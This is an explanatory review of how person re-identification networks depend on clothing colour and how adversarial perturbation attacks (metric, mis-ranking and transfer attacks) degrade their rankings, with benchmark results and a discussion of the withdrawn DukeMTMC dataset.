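# Colour reliance in person re-identification and vulnerability to adversarial attacks

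## How person re-identification works and how it is attacked

A person re-identification system takes an image of a person from one camera and searches for the same person in images from other cameras. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) lists security, retail analytics and smart cities among the uses of the technology. The images are usually small. Every image in Market-1501, a widely used test collection, is 128 by 64 pixels, so a face is perhaps ten pixels wide. The system therefore uses the whole figure, and most of the information available to it comes from clothing.

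Deep neural networks brought large gains on this task. *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) notes that the share of searches on Market-1501 that put the right person first had risen from 43.8% to 89.9%. But the same kind of network fails almost completely under adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately makes small changes to the images, often too small for a person to notice. One explanation is that the networks rely too heavily on the colour of clothes. Other explanations are that the weakness is common to neural networks in general, or that it comes from the data and objective used in training.

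### From a cropped image to a ranked list

Re-identification begins after a separate person detector has found the people in a video frame and cut out a rectangular crop around each one. The operator uses one crop, called the query, to search a collection of crops, called the gallery. A neural network turns each crop into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Much of the work on attacks uses ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network whose embeddings usually have 2,048 numbers.

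The system then computes the distance between the query's embedding and every embedding in the gallery. This may be the Euclidean (straight-line) distance or the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. The output is the gallery sorted from nearest to farthest. The system infers identity only from these distances, so anything that moves an embedding far enough will change the result, whether it is a turn of the body, different lighting or an attacker's interference.

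### How training shapes the embedding

The people in the test images never appear in the training images, because a camera operator searches for strangers and nobody could retrain the network for each new passer-by. A test on people from the training set would also largely measure how well the network had memorised them. Because the test people are new to the network, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch describe re-identification as an open-set problem in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*. The system never outputs a name, so an attacker cannot fool it by changing the predicted name.

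Training itself does use names, or rather identity numbers. Under the identity-classification loss, the network gets a temporary final layer with one output for each person in the training set. Zheng, Zheng and Yang (2017), in *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro*, used 751 outputs for Market-1501. A softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and for an image of person y the loss is

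L_ID = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the network assigns to the right person. The loss is about 0.11 when p(y) is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p(y) is 0.1, and training adjusts the network to bring it down. Afterwards the engineers discard the final layer and take the embedding from the layer beneath it. Distance appears nowhere in this loss. Images of one person end up close together as a by-product of telling that person apart from everyone else in the training set, and any feature that does the job will serve. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a training set with only one person in green, from which the network may wrongly learn that green is a distinguishing feature.

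The triplet loss works on distances directly. It takes three images at a time: an anchor a, a positive p (another image of the same person) and a negative n (an image of someone else). Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, write it as

L_tri = Σ max(0, m + D(a, p) − D(a, n))

where D is the distance between two embeddings, m is a margin and the sum runs over triplets. The loss reaches zero once the negative lies farther from the anchor than the positive does by at least m. *Bag of Tricks*, a common baseline recipe, has a margin of 0.3. If the positive lies at distance 0.3 and the negative at 0.5, the loss is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. As *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (2019) points out, distances of 1.3 and 1.5 give the same 0.1, because only the difference counts. Move the negative out from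 0.5 to 0.7 and the loss is zero, so that triplet no longer changes the network at all.

Most triplets reach that state early in training. Hermans and colleagues remark that a network learns nothing from repeatedly being shown that people in differently coloured clothes are different people, but does learn from different people who look alike. They therefore fill each training batch with several images of each of several people (18 people with four images each for their larger network) and pair every image with the farthest image of the same person and the nearest image of anyone else in the batch. This gives the network some reason to use cues other than colour, but only to the extent that the training set contains different people in similar clothes. Many current systems add the two losses, with a weight on the triplet term.

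### Rank-1 and mean average precision

Rank-1 is the share of queries whose closest gallery image shows the right person, regardless of how the other images are ranked. A query in Market-1501 has on average 14.8 correct images from other cameras, and a system that ranks one of them first is still scored as correct for that query even if it ranks the rest far down the list. Researchers therefore also report mean average precision (mAP).

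Take a query with two correct images in the gallery, and suppose that they turn up at ranks 1 and 4. At rank 1 the list so far has one correct image out of one, a precision of 1/1. At rank 4 it has two out of four, a precision of 2/4. The average precision is the mean of the precisions at the correct images:

AP = (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

If the same two images had come at ranks 2 and 4, the average precision would be (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5, and the query would count as a failure for rank-1. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries, so a test set of just these two queries would have an mAP of 62.5% and a rank-1 of 50%.

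Evaluation code does not always follow this formula exactly. *Scalable Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2015), which introduced Market-1501, defines average precision as the area under the curve of precision against recall (the fraction of correct images found so far). If straight lines join the points of that curve, the first list above scores 0.71 instead of 0.75. A difference of a point or two between papers may therefore come only from how average precision was calculated, but the effects of attacks are usually far larger.

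### The benchmark datasets

Three collections recur in the experiments on colour and on attacks.

| Dataset | Cameras | Identities | Images | Training images | Queries | Gallery images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 6 | 1,501 | 32,668 | 12,936 | 3,368 | 19,732 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 8 | 1,812 | 36,411 | 16,522 | 2,228 | 17,661 |
| MSMT17 | 15 | 4,101 | 126,441 | 32,621 | 11,659 | 82,161 |

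The Market-1501 images come from six cameras in front of a supermarket on the Tsinghua University campus. An automatic detector cropped the gallery images, often with poor alignment, while people drew the query crops by hand. Gallery images of the same person from the query's own camera do not count, so a system gets no credit for matching two nearly identical frames.

Wei and colleagues built MSMT17 because they thought earlier datasets were too easy. Twelve outdoor and three indoor cameras recorded its footage in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon on four days with different weather. A coat's colour in an image depends partly on the light, so clothing colour should be a less consistent cue here than in footage from a single scene. Wei and colleagues also found that models trained on one dataset perform poorly on others. A model they trained on CUHK03 ranked the right person first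 for only 2.0% of queries from PRID.

DukeMTMC-reID is a set of images cropped from DukeMTMC, a collection of videos recorded by eight cameras on the Duke University campus in March 2014. Papers often use the shorter name for both. Of the 1,812 people in DukeMTMC-reID, 1,404 appear in more than one camera, half of them in the training set and half in the test set. Each camera contributed 85 minutes of video from the same day, so hardly anyone will have changed clothes between cameras, and matching people by the colour of their clothes is close to a sound strategy.

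Duke has withdrawn the collection. The university's ethics board had approved recording in a defined indoor space, with the data available only on request. *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (The Duke Chronicle, 2019) reports that the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website, which Duke took down on 25 April 2019 with no plans to reopen it. Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, apologised to the people in the footage. Press reports and an investigation by the researcher Adam Harvey had prompted the board's inquiry. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) traces use of the data to Chinese military institutions, to companies with links to the surveillance of Uyghurs, and to work that US government agencies supported.

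Copies of DukeMTMC stayed in circulation after its withdrawal. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, sampled a fifth of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or its offshoots and counted 73 uses in papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawal. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes the retraction and the continued use, and *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) still reports results on the dataset. Conferences have become stricter. CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences, told its 2026 reviewers that using a withdrawn dataset is not in itself grounds for rejection but should invite "very close scrutiny", and it forbids them to ask for results on one. The objections concern consent and permission, so the older measurements on DukeMTMC-reID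 keep whatever scientific value they had, but new work has good reason to avoid the dataset.

### What an attacker changes, knows and wants

An attacker adds a perturbation to an image, which means a small change to its pixel values. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation bound ε is the most by which any of these values may move:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

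Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. With ε = 5, no value changes by more than about 2% of the 0–255 scale. The bound limits the size of each change but not the number of values changed, so an attacker may alter all 128 × 64 × 3 = 24,576 values in a Market-1501 image. Some papers divide the values by 255 and write the same bound as 5/255, or about 0.02.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel value affects the embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters but can try a transfer attack, which means preparing the perturbation on a substitute model, perhaps one trained on a different dataset, and using it on the target, where it may not work. Transfer is the more realistic threat to a surveillance operator who keeps the model private. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists,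 but not how easily an outsider could exploit it.

Attacks on re-identification are metric attacks, which change distances between embeddings because there is no class label to change. They can push an image away from other images of the same person or pull it towards images of somebody else. Bouniot and colleagues compared four such attacks in the white-box setting, altering only the queries and keeping ε at 5. On Market-1501, three of the four cut mAP from 67.22% to 0.05% for a triplet-trained model that ranked by cosine distance. This is close to a fully reversed ranking, since average precision would be about 0.04% if 15 correct images took the last places in a gallery of 19,732.

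Pushing suits someone who wants to drop out of a search, such as a fugitive or a thief whom a shop has on file. It would also suit a protester, or a member of a minority under the kind of surveillance that Harvey describes, and many people would side with the attacker in those cases. Pulling suits someone who wants the search to return another person, either to hide behind that person or to cast suspicion on them. Anyone who can alter the stored gallery, such as an insider, can hide one person from every later search. All these attacks on pixel values assume access to the image after the camera has taken it. Someone walking past a camera can change only what it records, through clothes, accessories or light, and cannot change individual pixels by five units.

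### Luminance and chrominance

To ask whether a model or an attack depends on colour, researchers need to separate colour from everything else in the image. The usual method splits each pixel into luminance, its brightness, and chrominance, which carries hue (which colour it is) and saturation (how vivid). Luminance is a weighted sum of the three values:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Green has the largest weight because the human eye is most sensitive to it. Two further numbers hold the chrominance, one for the blue difference and one for the red:

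Cb = 0.564 (B − Y)  and  Cr = 0.713 (R − Y)

Y, Cb and Cr together determine the original red, green and blue values, so the split loses no information. Setting Cb and Cr to zero gives the greyscale image, in which each pixel's red, green and blue values all equal Y. The network still receives three channels, so it needs no changes.

A red jacket with RGB values (200, 40, 40) and a green one with (40, 122, 40) both have a luminance of 88, so they are the same grey in greyscale. They differ only in Cr, which is about 80 for the red jacket and −34 for the green one. A black coat and a white coat remain as far apart in greyscale as they were in colour. Removing chrominance therefore removes hue and saturation but keeps the contrast between light and dark clothes, which is itself a strong clue to a person's identity.

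The same arithmetic applies to perturbations. Raising all three values of a pixel by 5 raises its luminance by 5 and leaves its chrominance unchanged. Raising red and blue by 5 and lowering green by about 3.5 leaves the luminance unchanged and shifts the colour towards magenta. Both changes are within a bound of ε = 5, because the bound limits the change in red, green and blue separately, regardless of whether brightness or colour changes.

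## How far re-identification models depend on colour

Researchers can measure how far a network depends on colour without attacking it. They remove or alter only the colour in ordinary test images and count how many matches the network still gets right. Greyscale conversion isolates colour best. Recolouring the clothes isolates it slightly less well, because the recolouring software may change other things too. Tests in which people change clothes come closest to what a camera operator faces, but a new outfit changes texture and outline as well as colour.

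### Why training rewards colour

A model can easily tell the people in a training set apart by colour, and the images contain few other cues. Engineers usually double the height and width of Market-1501 images before feeding them to a network, as in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026), but this adds no detail.

Faces would be the obvious substitute for colour. In *Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change*, Yang, Wu and Zheng (2020) tested a face recogniser on PRCC, their own collection of 33,698 images of 221 people from three cameras. The recogniser scores 99.28% on the standard Labeled Faces in the Wild test, but on PRCC it put the right person first for only 4.75% of queries, even though people wore the same clothes in both images. Random guessing among the 71 test people would give 1.4%.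 Yang and colleagues counted a query as a failure when the software found no face, for instance because the person had turned away. The faces it did find averaged about 30 by 25 pixels, more than twice the width of a face in Market-1501.

Body shape is also hard to recover from such images, since a person's outline changes with every step and turn. The colour of a jacket changes much less. *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody changes clothes in Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID or CUHK03, another common collection. Colour is therefore a steady predictor of identity. The usual ways of varying the training images do not discourage a network from using it, because flipping an image, cropping it at random or blanking out a rectangle changes where the clothes appear and how much of them remains, but not their colour.

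Before neural networks became the standard method, engineers chose colour as a cue by hand. Jang, Han and Kim (2014), in *Person Re-identification Based on Color Histogram and Spatial Configuration*, found the dominant colours on each part of the body, then compared two images by the layout of those colours and by their histogram (a count of the pixels of each colour). Neural networks have to learn this cue from training data, but the data make that easy.

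The mistakes of trained networks are consistent with reliance on colour. In *GreyReID*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked at ranked lists from PCB, a network that computes separate features for horizontal strips of the image, and found that most of the wrong people near the top wore colours similar to the query's. These examples are only suggestive, because people in similar colours may also look alike in other ways.

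### Greyscale images

Qi and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on colour images in the ordinary way and tested it on greyscale copies of the test images, made with the standard luminance formula. The copies kept the same identities, poses, backgrounds and contrast between light and dark. On Market-1501, mAP fell from 78.5% to 24.2%.

This result may not show dependence on colour, because the network was not trained on any greyscale images, and greyscale images may contain too little information to tell people apart. Qi and colleagues therefore trained a second ResNet-50 on greyscale images only and ran the same greyscale test on it.

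| Dataset | Colour-trained, colour test: mAP | Colour-trained, greyscale test: mAP | Colour-trained, greyscale test: rank-1 | Greyscale-trained, greyscale test: rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 78.5 | 24.2 | 46.4 | 79.8 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 68.5 | 17.7 | 30.9 | 66.2 |
| CUHK03 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 48.9 |

The greyscale-trained network beat the colour-trained one by 33 to 35 points of rank-1 accuracy on every dataset. So greyscale images hold enough information to find the right person for most queries in Market-1501, but a network trained on colour images does not use much of it.

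*Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (Li et al., 2020) repeated the test on six published networks and added two mixed conditions, in which only the queries or only the gallery images lose their colour. The table gives rank-1 and mAP on Market-1501 for three of the six. DG-Net, the best of them, encodes a person's appearance and body structure separately. The last row shows the results for the network Li and colleagues trained on both colour and greyscale copies of each image.

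| Network | Both in colour | Greyscale query, colour gallery | Colour query, greyscale gallery | Both in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDNet | 82.2 / 62.4 | 10.1 / 8.9 | 18.9 / 11.0 | 42.0 / 21.1 |
| PCB | 93.2 / 81.7 | 13.6 / 10.6 | 35.5 / 19.3 | 50.2 / 26.2 |
| DG-Net | 94.4 / 85.2 | 15.1 / 12.1 | 37.7 / 22.9 | 52.9 / 27.5 |
| CASE-Net | 94.6 / 85.7 | 80.4 / 60.3 | 81.4 / 60.8 | 81.6 / 60.5 |

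The results with all images in greyscale agree well with those of Qi and colleagues, although the networks differ and a separate group ran the tests. CASE-Net's 81.6% is also close to the 79.8% of the ResNet-50 trained on greyscale images, so about 80% rank-1 seems a fair estimate of what a network of this kind can achieve on greyscale Market-1501 images.

The colour-trained networks do much worse in the mixed conditions, and worst with a greyscale query against a colour gallery. This is probably because the embedding of a greyscale query lands near those of people in the gallery who really do wear grey and black. When every image is grey, all the embeddings move in broadly the same way, and the contrast between light and dark clothes still helps to distinguish people to some extent. The pattern was the same on DukeMTMC-reID, with lower numbers. DG-Net's rank-1 there fell from 86.3% to 38.6%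 when all images were greyscale and to 12.5% when only the queries were.

### Recoloured clothes

Greyscale removes colour from the whole picture. To change only the clothes, Li and colleagues used a generative model, a network that produces new images, to recolour the clothing in Market-1501 pictures. The resulting test set, Div-Market, has 24,732 images of 200 people. Each person appears in clothes of several colours, and different people can wear the same colour, so a network that matches by clothing colour will rank some images of other people above images of the right person.

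The six published networks, all trained on ordinary Market-1501 images, had rank-1 accuracy of only 9.2% to 19.7% and mAP of 1.0% to 2.2%. On the original Market-1501 test, their rank-1 accuracy was between 79.5% and 94.4%.

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Div-Market has over 120 images of each person, far more than Market-1501, and Li and colleagues give no result for the same 200 people in their original colours. The generative model may also leave artefacts that reduce a network's accuracy. Li and colleagues describe it as changing "the color or texture" of the clothing, so the test does not isolate hue. But CASE-Net reached 56.2% on the repainted images, so they still contain a good deal of identifying information, and damage to the images alone cannot account for scores below 20%.

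Li and colleagues also rendered 100 artificial people with a three-dimensional body model, each from six viewpoints and in ten walking poses. The training set showed 50 of them in unchanging clothes, and the test set showed the other 50 in changing clothes. Each person's body stayed the same, but the patterns on the clothes changed as well as the colours. The published networks ranked the right person first for 19.0% to 27.2% of queries, against 62.0% for CASE-Net. This test isolates colour less well than Div-Market does, and its images are less like those from real cameras.

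### Transformer models

The published networks in these tests are convolutional and date from 2019 or earlier. Many of the strongest current systems use transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch influence every other. The evidence on how far transformers depend on colour is less direct.

Psalta, Tsironis and Karantzalos (2025), in *What really matters for person re-identification?*, added small modules to CLIP-ReID, a vision transformer with an mAP of 89.6% on Market-1501. Each module represented one value of an attribute such as sleeve length, age or trouser colour, and hand-made labels determined which modules were switched on for each image. With all the labels, mAP rose to 95.5%. They fitted a regression over many combinations of labels to estimate what each attribute added. On Market-1501, lower-body clothing colour added 2.0 points of mAP and upper-body clothing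 colour 1.4, ahead of age at 1.2. Gender, sleeve length and hats added nothing measurable. On DukeMTMC-reID, lower-body colour again had the largest effect, at 0.6 points.

Clothing colour is thus among the most useful things to know about a person in these datasets, even for a strong transformer. However, the gain from colour labels does not show how much the transformer already used colour. A network that extracted clothing colour perfectly would gain nothing from a colour label, so the gain may partly reflect colour information that the network was missing.

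Work on visual place recognition, in which a system finds earlier photographs of the same location, suggests that some transformers may depend less on colour. *One Channel to Rule Them All* (2026) compares colour and greyscale input for this task. On the Nordland benchmark, EigenPlaces, an older model, ranked the right place first 7.6 percentage points more often in colour than in greyscale. For BoQ, a more recent transformer-based model, colour made an average difference of only 0.3 points. The paper attributes this to BoQ starting from DINOv2, a network pre-trained without labels, which had already learned to ignore changes in appearance. But place recognition gives a network less reason to learn colour than re-identification does, because a street keeps its structure when its colours change. Further training on a re-identification dataset like Market-1501 could restore the dependence on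 colour.

*Dual-Edged Homogeneous-Modality Similarity* (2026) covers searches among a mixture of ordinary and infrared images. Using greyscale in place of colour left rank-1 about the same, at 95.5% against 95.1%, but cut mAP from 55.8% to 34.7%. The top-ranked match was still usually correct without colour, but many of the harder matches were ranked lower. The infrared images make this a different task from Market-1501, and they give greyscale a special advantage because it makes ordinary images look more like infrared ones. Testing a current transformer on Market-1501 in greyscale would measure its dependence on colour directly and would need no new data.

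### When people change clothes

Wan and colleagues built VC-Clothes, a dataset of 19,060 images of 512 characters from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, recorded by four virtual cameras in different scenes. Each character wears the same outfit in front of cameras 2 and 3 and may wear another in front of camera 4. Wan and colleagues compared matching between cameras 2 and 3 with matching between cameras 3 and 4, and estimated that neural networks lose about 30% to 50% from a change of clothes. The drop in rank-1 accuracy ranged from 24.5 percentage points for the most robust network to 42.9 for a plain ResNet-50. Hand-designed features lost between 51 and 55 points.

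The two conditions differ in camera as well as clothes, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, and the scene and lighting change with the camera. They therefore ran a second test, in which they trained networks on cameras 3 and 4 and searched those cameras' images with queries from cameras 1 and 2, which were not used in training. Queries from camera 2 show people in an outfit that they also wear in the gallery, and queries from camera 1 show them in one that they do not. PCB's rank-1 accuracy was 72.3% with the familiar outfit and 53.9% with the new one. The other three networks lost between 9 and 17 points. These losses are smaller than those in the first test and are probably a better estimate of what the clothes contribute, though cameras 1 and 2 still film different scenes.

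The same dataset gives some evidence that the dependence comes from the training data. A model trained only on the two cameras with unchanging clothes scored a rank-1 of 93.9% on those cameras and 63.1% on all four. Training on all four cameras, which include changes of clothes, lowered the first score to 92.9% but raised the second to 90.8%. Some of that gain must come from training on all four scenes rather than from the changes of clothes, and the full set includes easy matches between images of a person in the same outfit.

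PRCC contains images of real people, who wear the same clothes for cameras A and B and different clothes, on another day, for camera C. Yang and colleagues tested colour images and contour sketches, which they made by running an edge detector over the images. The sketches have no colour and little shading. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for two networks.

| Input | Network | Same clothes | Changed clothes |
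|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | ResNet-50 | 74.80 | 19.43 |
| Colour | PCB | 86.88 | 22.86 |
| Contour sketch | ResNet-50 | 37.25 | 18.39 |
| Contour sketch | PCB | 57.36 | 22.48 |

When people changed clothes, PCB's score fell by 64 points on colour images and by 35 points on sketches, which contain no colour. A new outfit has different seams, hems, patterns and folds, which appear in a sketch as different lines. The camera and the day differ too. Much of the drop in a clothes-changing test can therefore be unrelated to colour, so the whole drop is not a measure of colour reliance. When clothes stay the same, PCB scores 30 points higher on colour images than on sketches, but that gain comes from texture and shading as well as colour.

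Yang and colleagues also compared results by which clothes people had changed. For the 23 people who changed only their upper-body clothes, PCB ranked the right person first for 24.47% of queries. When they gave the network only the upper half of the body, this fell to 2.02%, about chance level. With only the lower half, where the clothes were the same, it was 27.24%, slightly better than with the whole image. PCB was evidently matching clothes, and the new upper-body clothes only lowered its accuracy. For the 12 people who had also changed their lower-body clothes and things like shoes, bags or hair, PCB ranked the right person first for 9.58% of queries when given the whole image.

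Better training methods have since raised the scores, but models still do much worse when people change clothes. Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*, trained a ResNet-50 that ranked the right person first on PRCC for 99.8% of queries in the same clothes and 45.6% in changed clothes. A model from 2025 scored 100% and 61.6%. When Gu and colleagues removed the head and feet from the test images, their model's rank-1 accuracy fell only to 96.7% in the same clothes, but to 18.7% in changed clothes. So the clothed part of the body is nearly sufficient when the outfit stays the same, and much of the success in changed clothes depends on the head and feet. Even the feet are partly a clothing cue, because most people in the training set kept the same shoes.

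In a further experiment, they trained the network to tell outfits apart as well as people. Its mAP rose from 97.9% to 99.5% when people wore the same clothes, but its rank-1 accuracy fell from 45.6% to 33.1% when they had changed clothes. A standard benchmark, in which people do not change clothes, would have shown only the improvement.

Newer models may also use more than clothes. In *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), a transformer model did well both on datasets where people don't change clothes and on DeepChange, where everyone has several outfits. The paper attributes this to the model's use of body shape and head structure. The results on the datasets without clothing changes are weak evidence for this, since clothing alone could produce them, but the DeepChange results are better.

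## Three explanations of why these models are easy to attack

Researchers disagree about why these networks are easy to attack. The networks' dependence on clothing colour is a plausible cause, but a system can rely on a cue without being easy to fool through it.

### Colour as the natural target

Gong, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, argue that reliance on colour makes these models easy to attack. The same jacket looks different to different cameras because of lighting and camera quality, and a training set contains only a small part of that variation. A network therefore overfits easily, learning the particular shades in its training images and performing badly on others.

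They then looked at what attacks do to a search. Their example is a query that shows a person with a blue-grey striped top, greyish trousers and a backpack. Without an attack, the network finds this person even though the colours vary a little from camera to camera. Gong and colleagues attacked the query in three ways:

- Metric-IFGSM changes the query in small steps that move its embedding away from other images of the same person, so the attacker needs those images too.
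- The self metric attack, which Bouniot and colleagues devised, needs only the query. It adds random noise to a copy and pushes the two embeddings apart.
- Gong and colleagues' own attack, which did slightly more damage than the self metric attack, uses a copy with a random rectangle turned grey.

The people in the ranked list matched the colours of the query's top, trousers and backpack less and less from the first attack to the last. Gong and colleagues conclude that attacks naturally disturb colour, which is to be expected if colour is an important cue for retrieval.

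Earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks capture shape better, and Gong and colleagues infer that an attacker will target two features, colour and contour. They expect the attack to shift towards contours once a model copes better with changes of colour, and the perturbation they computed against such a model did damage the contours more. Including contours makes the colour explanation harder to refute, because damage to them now counts in its favour as well. It also limits the explanation to ordinary models, since a model that had stopped depending on colour would still have a weak point.

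The ranked lists are weak evidence that the attack works through colour. Any attack that moves the query's embedding far enough will return people unrelated to the query, and most people in a gallery wear other colours. The lists would look much the same if the attack had worked through texture or through patterns people cannot see. A better test would measure how much of the perturbation is a change in colour and whether the attack still works without that change.

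### The mis-ranking attack

The case against the networks rests on an attack by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*. They trained a generator, a network that takes an image and produces a perturbation for it, against a fixed re-identification model. The main part of its training objective is the mis-ranking loss:

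L = Σ max(0, max D²(x′, n′) − min D²(x′, p′) + Δ)

The sum runs over the attacked images x′ in a batch. The n′ are attacked images of other people, the p′ are other attacked images of the same person, D is the distance between embeddings and Δ is a margin. This loss reverses the triplet loss, so the generator learns to push away the nearest image of the same person and bring in the farthest image of anyone else.

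If an attacked image has squared distances of 0.2 and 0.4 to images of the same person and 1.1 and 1.5 to images of other people, and Δ is 0.3, the loss is 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.6. It reaches zero only when the farthest image of another person is closer than the nearest image of the right person by at least Δ. Every image of another person in the batch then ranks above every correct match, so minimising the loss pushes towards a complete reversal of the ranking, not just a wrong first result.

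The objective has three other parts. A misclassification term pushes the model's identity prediction towards unlikely people, a perception term keeps the attacked image looking like the original, and a second network learns to tell attacked images from real ones, which forces the generator to hide its changes. Wang and colleagues tested most of this on AlignedReID, a system that compares parts of the body as well as the whole figure. Its rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 fell from 91.8% without an attack to 13.7% with the misclassification term, 4.5% with the mis-ranking loss, and 1.4% with both.

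These figures are for ε = 16, about three times the bound that Bouniot and colleagues used. At ε = 10, rank-1 accuracy was 24.4%, so perturbation size matters a good deal for this attack.

Wang and colleagues then attacked nine more systems on Market-1501. The ten systems used three standard networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3), and some added body-part matching, attention modules or training images from a generative model. The attack reduced the rank-1 accuracy of all ten to between 0.9% and 5.0%. The method also works outside re-identification. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as ships and dogs, it cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 90.55% to 47.31% at ε = 8. Clothing cannot explain that result, which is a good reason to suspect a weakness that neural networks share.

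### Transfer to other datasets and models

Wang and colleagues emphasised transfer most. They trained the generator against AlignedReID and applied its perturbations to models that differed in training data, model type, or both. The table gives rank-1 accuracy at their default bound.

| What the attacker did not know | Model and dataset attacked | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | AlignedReID, Market-1501 | 91.8 | 1.4 |
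| Dataset | AlignedReID, CUHK03 | 61.5 | 4.9 |
| Dataset | AlignedReID, Market-1501 | 91.8 | 34.3 |
| Model | PCB, Market-1501 | 88.6 | 31.7 |
| Model | HACNN, Market-1501 | 90.6 | 14.8 |
| Model | LSRO, Market-1501 | 89.9 | 17.0 |
| Dataset and model | HACNN, CUHK03 | 48.0 | 3.6 |
| Dataset and model | LSRO, DukeMTMC-reID | 72.0 | 19.4 |

Wang and colleagues concluded from changing the dataset that differences between datasets lower a system's accuracy but do not cause the vulnerability. They concluded from changing the model that the "flaws of networks" should be the cause.

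The argument treats similar evidence in opposite ways. If an attack that transfers between datasets rules out the datasets as the cause, then an attack that transfers between networks should rule out the networks. A perturbation that fools two models exploits something they have in common. Networks trained on Market-1501 share their training images and usually much of their training objective. Market-1501 and CUHK03 also resemble each other, since nobody changes clothes in either. The transfer results do count against any explanation that depends on the peculiarities of one dataset or network.

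Transfer was weaker in later tests at ε = 8. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, retrained the mis-ranking attack against a plain re-identification network on DukeMTMC-reID. They report drop rates (the fall in average mAP divided by the average mAP before the attack) of 68.7% on the same kind of network trained on other datasets, 73.1% on eight other models trained on DukeMTMC-reID, and 43.8% when both the model and the dataset were different.

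The type of network also mattered. Among the eight models that shared a training set with the attacked one, the six convolutional networks had an mAP of 6.8% to 16.5% under attack, while the two transformers kept 34.5% and 42.9%. The attack was developed on a convolutional network, so the perturbations may work better against that type.

The earlier *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same DukeMTMC-reID queries and the same eight designs of target model, but trained the targets on Market-1501. The mis-ranking attack had a drop rate of 37.0%, about half the 73.1% it reached on targets trained on DukeMTMC-reID. This suggests that the weakness does not lie only in the networks. The comparison is rough, however, because even without an attack the models trained on Market-1501 averaged only 21.6% mAP on DukeMTMC-reID,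 against 65.0% for those trained on DukeMTMC-reID.

Gong and colleagues also changed what a network learned without changing its design. Under the transferred mis-ranking attack, their DenseNet's rank-1 accuracy rose from 19.8% to 81.1% when they trained it partly on greyscale and sketch-like images and resized each test image several times. Resizing disrupts fine noise of any kind, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the altered colours.

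All these tests measure whether one perturbation fools two models, not how vulnerable each model is to a perturbation made for it. A transformer that resists noise prepared on a ResNet-50 may fail just as badly when the attacker has the transformer's parameters, so low transfer is not evidence that a model is safe.

### Brittle patterns in the data

Wang and colleagues designed their generator to learn general features because of a theory in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The theory attributes the transfer of attacks between networks to the data rather than to flaws in the networks. According to the theory, ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the right answer very well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive. Two networks trained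 on similar data will learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to an average of zero, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

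E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is called non-robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation bound as well as the feature.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10. They picked a wrong category at random for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a network placed it in that category, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong, but a new network trained on these images did well on the ordinary test images. Only the perturbations linked the images to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the true categories. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks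 well. They conclude that vulnerability is a property of the dataset as well as of the training method, and allow that it can have other causes.

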